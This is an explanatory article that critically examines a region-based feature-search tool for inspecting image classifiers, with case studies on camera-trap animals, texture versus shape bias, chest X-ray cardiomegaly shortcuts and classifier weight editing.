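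The background result is almost inevitable, because a fixed camera photographs the same bushes again and again, while other cameras photograph different ones. The result does not show that the network ignores the bushes when it names an animal. It could even be a cause for concern, because a network could use features that identify a location to guess the species.

Ulrich and Fong write that their results support an earlier finding that the model can "generalize fairly well". They cite *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, such as coming from other hospitals or cameras. For iWildCam, the WILDS team trained ResNet-50 on photographs from 243 cameras, then tested it on photographs taken by those cameras on other days and on photographs from new cameras.

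They used two measures. Accuracy is the share of photographs with the right label. Macro F1 gives every species the same weight. For one species, F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of photographs labelled as that species that really show it) with recall $R$ (the share of photographs of the species that the network finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all species. Suppose 95 of 100 photographs show deer and 5 show tapirs, and a network labels everything "deer". Its accuracy is 95 percent, but its F1 is 0.97 for deer and 0 for tapirs, so its macro F1 is 0.49.

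| | Cameras from training | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, validation set | 82.5 | 62.7 |
| Accuracy, test set | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| Macro F1, validation set | 48.8 | 37.4 |
| Macro F1, test set | 47.0 | 31.0 |

Only the accuracy on the test set fits the description "fairly well". Macro F1 on the same photographs fell by a third, and the WILDS team concluded that performance dropped "substantially and consistently". They suspect that the network learned to expect particular species at particular locations. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret, because about a third of the photographs contain no animal and the share varies from camera to camera. WILDS isn't a random sample of real-world changes either, since the team chose datasets with large drops. But Ulrich and Fong searched this dataset, and the evidence from it doesn't support their summary.

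A few well-chosen queries can easily miss such a drop in macro F1. If a user highlights a clear photograph of a common animal, the search will probably find others, and the user learns nothing about the rare species that lower the score. The match also has to involve a camera that was absent from training, because similar features at two training cameras show only that the network learned to fit its training labels.

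Later work on iWildCam had the same problem with rare species. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced a training method called Fish, which raised accuracy on new cameras by about one percent over standard training. Its macro F1 was one percent lower than that of the researchers' own standard networks and three percent lower than the WILDS figure.

Removing the background seems to help more. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a program called MegaDetector finds the animal, and a classifier then names the species from the cropped picture. On new datasets the system reached a macro F1 of 0.902, with similar accuracy in desert, savanna and woodland. This score can't be compared with the 31.0 on iWildCam (0.31 on the same scale), because the photographs and species are different. The WILDS team deliberately left MegaDetector out of their standard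 networks, although they expected it to improve the results.

### The cow among horses

One query photograph showed a cow in daylight, but the network labelled it a horse. The best match from the same location scored 0.96. The best matches from other locations scored 0.94 and 0.93, and Ulrich and Fong found that both showed horses.

In the search results, the features over the cow already resembled those of horses at other places, with other backgrounds, by conv5. This makes it less likely that the network represented the cow much like other cows and the final layer weighted those features badly. It also makes it less likely that the wrong label came mainly from the background, a field where horses usually graze. Someone fixing the error would therefore start with how the network tells cows from horses, perhaps by adding photographs of cows from more locations, before trying to adjust the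 final layer.

This is still a modest addition, because a network that answers "horse" for a picture of one large animal will probably have horse-like features as late as conv5. Repeating the search in conv4 could show whether the resemblance begins earlier. The user would also have to cover the surroundings to check that grass and fences didn't produce the match.

The search might also have returned horses simply because they were the closest animals available. Each camera photographs its own mix of species, and few other cameras in the search dataset may have photographed cows. Cows make up 2 percent of iWildCam's 203,029 photographs, or about 4,000, which puts them among the ten most common categories, but this explanation depends on how many appear at other locations. The user can test it by counting those cows and checking how far down the ranking the first one comes. A cow in fourth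 place would suggest that the network hardly separates the two species, while a cow in thousandth place would suggest that it represents this particular cow as a horse.

### Why 0.9 in one search is not 0.9 in another

The horses were the wrong animal but scored 0.94, above the 0.9 that Ulrich and Fong offer as a sign of good animal features. The search with the drawn unicycle wheel found the right objects, with scores below 0.8. Scores from different queries don't share a common scale, for several reasons.

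The size of the highlighted region matters because a larger region has more cells to match. For a mask of ones, the score can be written in terms of the similarity of each pair of cells:

$$\mathrm{score} = \sum_p \omega_p \cos(\mathbf{a}_p, \mathbf{b}_p), \qquad \omega_p = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{a}_p\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}_p\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_p$ and $\mathbf{b}_p$ are the vectors at matching cells, and $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the full lists for the two regions. The weights $\omega_p$ never add up to more than one, so a region scores above 0.9 only if nearly all of its strong cells match. Suppose one candidate in a thousand matches any given cell well. In 50,000 images with 7 by 7 grids, a single highlighted cell has 2.45 million candidates and about 2,450 good matches. Two neighbouring cells have 2.1 million candidates, but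 if the cells varied independently, only about two candidates would match both. Real neighbouring cells are similar, so the number of good matches falls less sharply. Even so, a large wheel in one picture will tend to have fewer good matches than a small wheel in another, because it covers more cells.

The number of candidates matters because the top score is a maximum, so adding images can raise it but never lower it. In iWildCam, the number of photographs per location ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. The cameras also shoot in short bursts, so the cow's best match at its own location may be the same cow a moment later. In that case, the score of 0.96 mostly reflects how close together in time the photographs were taken, and it is a poor standard of comparison for the horses.

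A picture's best score also depends on how common its content is in the dataset. A network might have three channels that respond to peppers, to mosques and to the look of a drawing. A photograph of a pepper would have the vector (3, 0, 0), and a drawing of one would have (3, 0, 4). Their similarity would be 9/15 = 0.6, although the network recognised the pepper equally well in both. If the dataset contains hardly any drawings, the drawing may score no higher than 0.6. This may be what happened to the drawn unicycle wheel. A low score for a drawing therefore doesn't prove that the network failed to recognise the object.

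Unrelated regions can score well above zero. The vectors (10, 3, 0) and (10, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 100/109, or about 0.92. If the first channel is that strong for every image, a score of 0.92 is not evidence that the regions are related.

Counting correct neighbours avoids most of these difficulties. A researcher could take a hundred photographs and a hundred drawings of peppers, highlight regions of the same size in each, and record how many of the top five results show peppers. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 categories, so a random result would be right one time in a thousand. To interpret the scores, the researcher could run the same masks on pictures of unrelated objects and see how high their best matches score.

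For iWildCam, the researcher should leave out photographs from the query's own burst, which the dataset identifies, and draw equal numbers from each location. The background patch should also be as large as the animal. Ulrich and Fong provide public notebooks for both experiments, so these checks would need little new code. They advise users to back up impressions from the tool with quantitative analysis.

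### Texture or shape?

Ulrich and Fong describe the neighbours in the mosque results as sharing textures but not the building, which fits the well-known claim that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and asked people and networks to name the result. People mostly went by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by texture. Researchers still commonly assume this "texture bias". *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), for instance, takes it as the starting point for new training methods.

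Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the experiment gave texture an advantage, because the texture images also carried colour and pieces of outline, and the texture covered the background as well as the object. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each network kept on 800 photographs from 16 categories.

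| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. However, the interventions were not equally strong. In their measurements, which used almost the same filter settings, smoothing left 52 percent of the texture, while the finer shuffle left only 18 percent of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between squares. The results are evidence against the idea that texture alone determines the labels, but the gap between 80 and 28 percent probably exaggerates how much more local shape matters.

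Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question whether the 2019 images show their shapes and textures clearly. In a study with 88 participants, agreement about the textures was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual score divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers. They criticise it because a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. With clearer images, from categories chosen because either shape or texture identifies them well, convolutional networks recognised an average of 46 percent of the shapes and 63 percent of the textures. Kim and colleagues also think Burgert's group didn't fully account for fine texture, so the question remained open in 2026.

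The drawings in the VFS experiment can't show whether the network relies on local shape or texture, because a line drawing removes texture, colour, shading and background all at once. Kim and colleagues recount that Geirhos and colleagues considered sketches for their own study, but sketches were too unlike the networks' training images. The different results for the wheel and the pepper are consistent with a reliance on local shape, since a drawing keeps a wheel's rim and spokes but loses a pepper's colour and shine. But fine lines spreading from a hub could equally count as texture, and the experiment used only one drawing of each object.

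Region search could still add to these experiments, which judge networks by the labels they assign. A network may encode shape in its deeper layers but make little use of it in assigning labels. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) measures the features directly. It compares the last convolutional layer's responses to pairs of images that share a shape, and to pairs that share a texture, and estimates how many channels encode each.

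A researcher could do something similar with VFS, starting with the ordinary photograph of a bell pepper, for which the search returned other peppers with scores above 0.9. The next searches would use the same photograph in greyscale, then with its surface smoothed, then as a tracing of its outlines. Using the same mask and search dataset throughout would make the scores much easier to compare. If the greyscale search returned no peppers, neither texture nor shape would be the main explanation for the failed drawing.

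## Asking which part of a chest X-ray a diagnosis depends on

A network can diagnose a disease correctly by relying on a part of the X-ray that doesn't show the disease, such as a tube that doctors inserted after finding it. Ulrich and Fong used VFS to examine how a classifier diagnosed cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The classifier was DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block. It was trained to recognise 14 conditions using ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

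### One patient, two searches

Ulrich and Fong chose an X-ray that the network had correctly labelled as cardiomegaly and searched twice, using the last feature map. The nearest neighbours were hearts of other patients with cardiomegaly when they highlighted the heart, but came from patients with mixed diagnoses when they highlighted the right lung.

Ulrich and Fong acknowledge that the top five results of the two searches differed only slightly, so most of the evidence comes from the rest of the dataset. For each search, they scored every image against the query and drew box plots, which show the median and the range of the middle half of the scores, for images with and without cardiomegaly. Images with cardiomegaly tended to score higher in the heart search, while the two distributions were virtually identical in the lung search.

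Five results would be too few to rely on anyway, because cardiomegaly is rare in this collection. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports it in 540 of the 21,834 X-rays in its ChestX-ray14 test set, or 2.5 percent. At that rate, five random X-rays would have only about a 12 percent chance of including a case. Even one or two cases among the lung's neighbours would therefore be weak evidence that the lung features contain some information about the heart.

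Scores from different searches have no common scale, so comparing two groups of images within one search is better controlled. The search uses the same query vector and the same mask for both groups. Comparing their median scores also makes group size matter less, because the median, unlike the highest score, doesn't tend to rise with the number of images.

The lung search also helps check whether the X-ray machine affects the scores. If most of the cardiomegaly images came from one machine, its traces would probably show over the lungs too, and the lung scores would differ between the groups.

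This doesn't rule out differences that show mainly over the heart, such as those caused by the direction of the X-ray beam. In a front-to-back view, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to stand, the heart looks larger because it lies further from the detector. About 38 percent of the X-rays in Chapagai and colleagues' test set use this view. If it is more common among the cardiomegaly cases, it could explain part of the gap in the box plots, and the user should compare only images with the same view. ChestX-ray14 also averages between three and four X-rays per patient, so a close match may show the same heart on another day unless the search leaves out the query's own patient.

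### Features that the output may not use

Ulrich and Fong conclude that the prediction of cardiomegaly is "correlated specifically with the heart region". Their box plots show that the features over the heart vary with the diagnosis. But enlarged hearts look alike, so nearly any network that represents size and shape would give them similar features, whether or not it uses those features for diagnosis. Repeating the heart search with a network trained only on ordinary photographs could test this. If its box plots separated the groups just as well, the separation would be weak evidence of how this classifier makes its diagnosis.

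A network can have such features without using them. Suppose one channel responds to the width of a heart, a second to any heart and a third to pacemakers. The query's heart cell is (3, 4, 0). Another enlarged heart has the same vector and scores 1, while a normal heart, (0, 4, 0), scores 16/20 = 0.8. The heart search clearly separates enlarged hearts from normal ones. But if the weights for cardiomegaly are (0, 0, 1), neither heart adds anything to the class score, and the network diagnoses from the pacemaker below the collarbone.

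The lung result has the opposite weakness, because cells with similar vectors can contribute differently to the class score. Two lung cells with the vectors (10, 1) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so their similarity scores would look the same in a box plot. But if the second channel has a weight of 20 for cardiomegaly, the first cell's local score is 20 points higher. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the most active channels and doesn't include the learned weights used to compute the class score.

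The user can look at DenseNet-121's weights directly. Like ResNet-50, the network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so its score for cardiomegaly is also an average of local scores plus a constant. Adding up the local scores for the cells over the heart would show how much those cells contributed to the total. It wouldn't show which pixels mattered, because each cell's score also depends on the surrounding pixels.

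A diagnosis of cardiomegaly depends on the area around the heart as well as the heart itself. Doctors often judge the condition by the cardiothoracic ratio, which *Deep Learning Models for Calculation of Cardiothoracic Ratio from Chest Radiographs* (2021) defines as the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest width of the chest inside the ribs. The usual limit is 0.5. A heart 15 cm wide is above it in a chest 28 cm wide, with a ratio of 0.54, but below it in a chest 32 cm wide, with a ratio of 0.47. A network that used only the heart's pixels couldn't distinguish these two cases.

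The labels don't follow the ratio exactly either, since software extracted them from radiologists' written reports. *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection using Deep Learning Approach* (2020) compares the labels with the ratio on NIH X-rays for which experts had accepted the automatic measurements. The ratio was below 0.5 in 19 of the 213 images labelled with cardiomegaly, and above 0.5 in 40 of the 212 images without that label. Mislabelled images would tend to narrow the gap between Ulrich and Fong's box plots, so the heart features may follow heart size more closely than the plots suggest.

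### Covering or changing the heart

To test whether the output depends on the heart, a researcher has to change that part of the image and see how the output changes. The simplest way is to black out the heart and record how far the cardiomegaly score falls. But a large black rectangle is unlike anything in the training images and could lower the score wherever it is placed.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a controlled masking test for systems that answer questions about X-rays. For 452 cases, the researchers blacked out the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding. As controls, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size in a far corner of the image, and another at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest. If a system relies on the finding, its answer should change under the first mask and stay the same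 under the others. The test is harder to apply to an enlarged heart, which crosses the midline and takes up more than half the width of the chest, leaving little room for a second rectangle.

Covering the heart also removes it entirely, whereas the question is how the network would respond to a smaller one. Image-generating programs may come closer to answering this. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces one that edits real chest X-rays to test classifiers for shortcuts, which are features that occur with a disease in the training data but aren't signs of it. Its developers suspect that networks trained on several conditions at once use one condition as evidence for another. For example, a network might use fluid around the lungs as evidence of cardiomegaly, since heart failure often causes both. A researcher could test this by removing only the fluid from the image and checking whether the cardiomegaly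 score drops.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, blacked out parts of 93,203 chest X-rays from another collection, PadChest. They trained separate DenseNet-121 networks on the full images, on images with the lungs blacked out along their outline, and on images with a rectangle covering the lungs and heart blacked out. They also trained networks on the reverse of each mask, which leaves only the lungs or only the rectangle visible. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

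Networks given images without the lungs or heart still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for all five conditions in the study. They also did better than a simple statistical model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the view. That model reached 0.77 for cardiomegaly, so a network could get a useful clue by estimating age or recognising the view from the edges of the picture. A radiology resident who looked at 35 cases with the lungs or the whole rectangle blacked out found the condition in only two, one of which was a case of cardiomegaly with the heart still visible.

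These results show that an X-ray contains plenty of information about a diagnosis outside the organs concerned, but not that a network uses it when the organs are visible. The networks trained on full images are better evidence of whether it does. For every condition, they did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. This is worrying for pneumonia, where the lungs alone gave results close to guessing, but reasonable for cardiomegaly, because the mask follows the lungs' outline and leaves the heart visible.

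Sourget and colleagues also compared the pooled vectors of covered and uncovered images, which bears on VFS. In photographs of the eye, covering the optic disc, where doctors look for signs of glaucoma, hardly changed the vector (cosine similarity 0.97). Yet networks trained and tested without the disc reached an AUC of only 0.58. Sourget and colleagues suggest that the vectors may be similar simply because the two images share most of their pixels, and they advise caution in interpreting such similarities.

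### Drains, pacemakers and hospitals

Sourget and colleagues also found a plausible shortcut for cardiomegaly. They used SHAP, a method that hides many combinations of image areas and estimates how much each area contributes to the output. In one patient, a pacemaker raised the score for cardiomegaly, although the heart contributed too. Pacemakers are more common in patients with heart disease, but they don't enlarge the heart. In VFS, highlighting the heart would also include the pacemaker's wires, which run into it, so the search could return other hearts with wires. The right lung would be a poor control because it usually contains no part of the device.

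The best-known shortcut of this kind involves pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains but 0.770 on images without. Patients without drains most need the diagnosis, because a drain usually means a doctor has already made it. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes such a network as overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

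Region search could help users discover a shortcut like this, because they don't have to suspect it beforehand. If a user highlights a collapsed lung and every result contains a drain, covering the drain is an obvious next step. Other shortcuts are harder to see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists the hospital where the X-ray was taken and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and notes that some signals are invisible to people. A user could look at a hundred neighbours without noticing that they all came from the same machine. But if the dataset records the machine or the view, the user can split the box plots by machine or view instead of by diagnosis, and a gap between the groups would show that the features encode that information.

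All the images in ChestX-ray14 come from one hospital, at NIH, so testing for differences between hospitals requires X-rays from elsewhere. Chapagai and colleagues trained their own DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 and applied it to X-rays from Stanford Hospital. It still usually scored patients with cardiomegaly above those without it, with an AUC above 0.82. But with the decision threshold chosen at NIH, it detected only 14 percent of the cases at Stanford, compared with 41 percent at NIH.

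A stronger version of the VFS experiment would therefore highlight the hearts of perhaps a hundred patients and search the images from each hospital separately. It should include patients whose cardiomegaly the network missed and healthy patients whom it wrongly flagged. If the wrongly flagged hearts also have mostly cardiomegaly hearts as neighbours, the search explains the mistake without making the diagnosis more trustworthy, as with the cow among horses. Covering the heart in the same hundred images would show how often the diagnosis depends on the heart when the heart's neighbours are mostly cardiomegaly hearts.

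### When a heatmap lands on the heart

Saliency maps seem to be a quicker way to find out, since they mark the places that raise the score. They look very accurate for cardiomegaly. In Chapagai and colleagues' NIH test, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologist's box in 96 percent of cases.

However, the heart is large and always in nearly the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much this helps. He drew a box around the brightest part of each map. As controls, he moved the box to the centre of the image, to a random place or a short distance away, keeping its size the same. A box counted as correct if at least a tenth of it lay inside the radiologist's box. For cardiomegaly, the best of these controls was correct every time with class activation maps, the local scores that Grad-CAM derives its map from in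 such networks. This test is more lenient than checking where a single peak falls, but the result suggests that a map could do well on cardiomegaly without depending on the individual patient.

For the other seven findings in Qiu's main test, a moved box was a weaker baseline, but class activation maps clearly beat it on only two. Grad-CAM beat it on three or four, depending on how he measured overlap. Radiologists did better in a similar test on Stanford X-rays, beating the moved boxes on four to seven findings out of seven or eight. In Chapagai and colleagues' test, also on Stanford X-rays, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outlined finding 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent for the points that radiologists marked.

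A network can also make a wrong diagnosis when its map highlights the right place. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this could distinguish the network's correct positive diagnoses from its false alarms. On NIH images, the measure had an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing, while the network's own confidence had an AUC of 0.65. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been errors in the NIH labels, but the measure was also close to guessing on images from Stanford, which radiologists had checked. On images from two hospitals in Vietnam, its AUC was higher, at 0.62, but still below that of the network's confidence. The measure covers the whole chest, so it can't show whether a network used the heart or a lung.

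### Pathologists who searched by region

The closest test of region search with clinicians comes from pathology, where doctors examine tissue under a microscope. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built SMILY, a program that finds similar tissue images from earlier patients, with their diagnoses. It was meant to help doctors find useful cases, and there was no classifier to explain.

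A SMILY user can crop part of an image and search again with the crop. SMILY runs the crop through its network as a separate picture, so nothing outside the crop can influence the match, whereas VFS selects cells from a feature map of the whole image. The user can also pick good results and search for more like them, or move sliders for medical concepts such as fused glands. Each slider shifts the query vector in a direction learned from labelled examples.

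Cai and colleagues first tested cropping alone on ten images in which the important gland took up only about a quarter of each one. One pathologist cropped the gland, and two others rated how much of that structure appeared in the results, without knowing which results came from the crop. With cropping, the average rating rose from 2.8 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale.

Twelve other pathologists then assessed six prostate images that experts had disagreed about. Each used SMILY for three images and an ordinary ranked list of similar images for the other three. All the differences in the table are statistically significant.

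| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | SMILY | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the system's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Likelihood of using it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

Cai and colleagues found that the pathologists trusted SMILY more, but found no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. With twelve people and six images, the study could have detected only a large effect. The pathologists had all three search tools at once, so their ratings don't show how much cropping contributed.

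The pathologists sometimes used SMILY much as VFS is meant to be used. When SMILY returned something unexpected, they formed theories about which features the algorithm had matched, then cut out the suspected gland and searched again to see whether the results changed. This suggests that experts with no background in machine learning will use region search to investigate a network without being told to. But the study didn't test whether their theories were right, so it can't show that VFS users would understand a classifier correctly.

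The two tools also need different kinds of similarity. *Similar image search for histopathology* points out that a doctor may want images with the same stain, the same tissue structure or the same disease, and the best results depend on which. A VFS user wants images with similar features inside the network. Cai and colleagues warn that people who refine a search step by step may keep going until the results support what they already believed. This risk applies to both tools. For example, a researcher who expects the network's diagnosis to depend on the heart could easily stop searching as soon as the results show enlarged hearts.

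## Checking whether an edit to a classifier worked

VFS can also show how editing a network's weights changes its features. Ulrich and Fong tried this on VGG16, the network that mistook vehicles on snow for snowmobiles or snowplows. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) had changed one of VGG16's layers so that the network would process snow as if it were asphalt.

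The usual remedy would be to collect photographs of vehicles on snow and train the network further on them, which is called fine-tuning. But such photographs may be hard to find, and a network that learns to recognise cars on snow may still fail on scooters. Santurkar and colleagues wanted to use a single example to correct how the network handles snow for every kind of vehicle.

### Making snow look like road

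The editing method adapts one that David Bau and colleagues developed for image-generating networks, where it could turn every dome in the generated pictures into a tree. The method treats a layer as a memory that stores pairs of vectors. At each cell, the layer receives one vector, called the key, and produces another, called the value. In the simplest case, the layer multiplies the key $k$ by a matrix of weights $W$, so the value is $Wk$. The method searches for new weights $W'$ that turn the key for snow into the value for road.

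Santurkar and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a police van, marked the road by hand and made a copy with a snow texture pasted over it. They ran the snowy copy through the network up to the input of the last convolutional layer, which gave a key $k^*_{ij}$ for each cell. They ran the original photograph one layer further to get the values $v^*_{ij}$. A program then looked for the change that brought the layer's output for the snowy copy closest to its output for the original:

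$$\min_{\Lambda}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\big\lVert v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\big\rVert \quad\text{with}\quad W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top .$$

Here $f$ is the layer, $S$ is the set of cells, and $d$ is the main direction of the snowy copy's keys. The matrix $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the keys of the test images, and it records which channels are often active, alone or together. The program adjusts only the vector $\Lambda$, in 20,000 small steps. Multiplying the new weights by any key shows what the edit does:

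$$W'k = Wk + (d^\top C^{-1}k)\,\Lambda .$$

The edit adds the same vector $\Lambda$ to every cell's output, scaled by a number that depends on how closely the cell's key resembles snow. This is a rank-one change.

The matrix $C$ limits the edit's effect on everything else. Suppose snow has the key (1, 1), where the first channel responds to any white surface and the second only to snow. White surfaces are common and snow is rare, so $C$ might have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $d$ = (1, 1), the edit changes the output for snow by $1.01\Lambda$, but changes the output for a white wall with the key (1, 0) by only $0.01\Lambda$. Without $C$, the output for the wall would change half as much as the output for snow.

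Bau's group included only the cells that show the object to be replaced. Santurkar and colleagues got better results with all the cells and used them all for the snow edit, so the target included the van as well as the road. The procedure uses no class labels.

### Accuracy on real snow

To test the edit, Santurkar and colleagues searched Flickr for seven ImageNet categories that often appear with roads, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters, each "on snow". They found about 20 suitable photographs per category, but only 9 of traffic lights. The edit lowered the error rate in several categories, although the example showed a police van, which was not among them. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. With 20 photographs, each one accounts for five percentage points of the error rate, so the test is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

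In a larger test, software found objects such as wheels or grass in existing photographs and repainted them to look like wood, snow or graffiti. After an edit based on three examples from one category, errors in other categories often fell by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning typically caused more errors in the other categories than it fixed. Santurkar and colleagues considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percent, so the small loss of accuracy was a condition of the test rather than a result.

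### The same search in both versions

Ulrich and Fong highlighted the snowy ground in several photographs and searched ImageNet's validation set with each version of VGG16.

| Photograph | Neighbours in the original network | Neighbours in the edited network |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle on snow | surfaces such as snow and ice | roads with cars |
| Second vehicle on snow | white surfaces, some of them snow or ice | three asphalt roads in the top six, no snow or ice |
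| Scooter on snow | ice, floors and a tabletop, no cars or scooters | cars in four of the top five |

In the workshop version of the paper, Ulrich and Fong also report snowmobiles and snowplows among the original network's neighbours. The scooter's neighbours, though, include floors and a tabletop, which have little to do with winter, so the network may have represented the snow in that image simply as a smooth, pale surface.

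A comparison like this needs a second set of stored features, computed with the edited network. The search also has to use the edited layer or a later one, because earlier layers are unchanged and would return identical results. Ulrich and Fong don't name the layer they searched, but it must have been the edited layer or the pooling step directly after it, since VGG16's later layers have no grid of cells.

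The scores from the two searches aren't comparable. Suppose two unrelated regions have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. If an edit adds (2, 2) to both, they become (3, 2) and (2, 3), and their similarity rises to 12/13, or about 0.92, although their content is no more alike. A higher score after the edit therefore doesn't mean a better match. The user can compare only which images each search returns and in what order, as with two networks trained separately. Counting the roads among the top hundred results for each of the roughly 130 Flickr photographs would give a firmer answer than looking at the top five or six for three photographs.

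### How independent is this evidence?

The edit was designed to bring the features of snow close to those of road, at practically the same point in the network where the search compares features. Finding asphalt among the neighbours is therefore partly what the edit was designed to achieve. It does show that the change carried over from a pasted texture to real snow, and from one road to roads in other photographs. But the Flickr test had already shown that the edit worked on real snow, with many more photographs and without using the features that the edit had targeted.

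The choice of photographs weakens the evidence further. In the first two rows of the table, the original network mislabelled the vehicle and the edited one labelled it correctly. The edit changed only one layer, so that layer's output must have changed too, and the search could only show how.

Photographs that the edited network still gets wrong would be more useful, because they can help separate two kinds of failure that accuracy alone can't. If the nearest neighbours of the snow in them are now asphalt, the edit changed the features as intended, but something else, perhaps the vehicle itself, still leads to the wrong label. If the neighbours are still snow and ice, the edit didn't work on the features of this kind of snow, and a second example might help.

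Ulrich and Fong also conclude that vehicles on snow are now more similar to vehicles on asphalt than to other objects on snow. But they highlighted the ground, and photographs of asphalt usually include cars. To test the claim about vehicles, a user would have to highlight the scooter instead of the snow beneath it.

A saliency map could show whether the snow still raised the score for "snowplow" after the edit, but not what the network represents the snow as. If the snow no longer raised the score, the network might now represent it as road, or it might have stopped using the ground altogether.

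For some edits, the location that a saliency map marks is enough to check the result. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, repaired networks with a backdoor, which had been trained on mislabelled pictures to give a certain label to anything containing a small planted pattern. One network labelled a lizard with the pattern as a tench, a kind of fish. After the edit, the label was correct and the saliency map marked the lizard. The pattern should never affect the label, so a map that no longer marks it is good evidence of a repair. The ground under a car is a harder case, because a road is a legitimate clue that the object on it is a vehicle.

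### What else the edit changed

An edit that makes snow resemble asphalt could make the network worse at recognising things that belong on snow. Santurkar and colleagues checked this on the 246 ImageNet test images in which software had detected snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 percent, a difference of three images. This is reassuring, but the network labels only 73.70 percent of all test images correctly, so these images were unusually easy for it, and its features could probably shift a lot before many of their labels changed.

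An average over 246 images can also hide damage to one category. Santurkar and colleagues warn that the edit may be unsuitable if snow is essential for recognising some category, and ImageNet includes both snowmobiles and snowplows. Such damage appeared in their second experiment, which used CLIP, a network that labelled household objects as iPods if someone stuck a paper with the word "iPod" on them. Fine-tuning several layers corrected most of these errors, but the network then labelled other pictures as teapots, the category of the training example, and recognised fewer real iPods. Editing corrected all the errors without much harm to normal pictures.

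Region search could help find side effects that the labels don't reveal. A user could highlight the snow on a ski slope in both versions of VGG16. If its nearest matches become asphalt in the edited version, the edit has also changed how the network represents ski slopes, and the network may be getting the label right only because of the skis. The user could also check the floors and tabletops that the original network grouped with snow, since the edit may have moved them towards asphalt too.

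Researchers still disagree about how harmful edits are. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) claims that changing a single weight does little or no harm to other categories. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) argues that editing has remained mostly academic because researchers assess its side effects inadequately. Accuracy alone can hide side effects, because it stays the same if an edit breaks ten correct answers and fixes ten wrong ones. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) therefore measures separately how many correct answers become wrong and how many wrong answers become correct.

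Yang and colleagues report a larger drop in overall accuracy than Santurkar's group allowed. With one clean example, editing the last layer of an ImageNet network cut the backdoor's success rate from 87.24 to 3.01 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 69.05 to 67.87 percent. When their program chose which layers to edit, the backdoor's success rate fell to 1.61 percent and accuracy to 66.77 percent. With twenty examples, accuracy was 68.84 percent, close to its original level.

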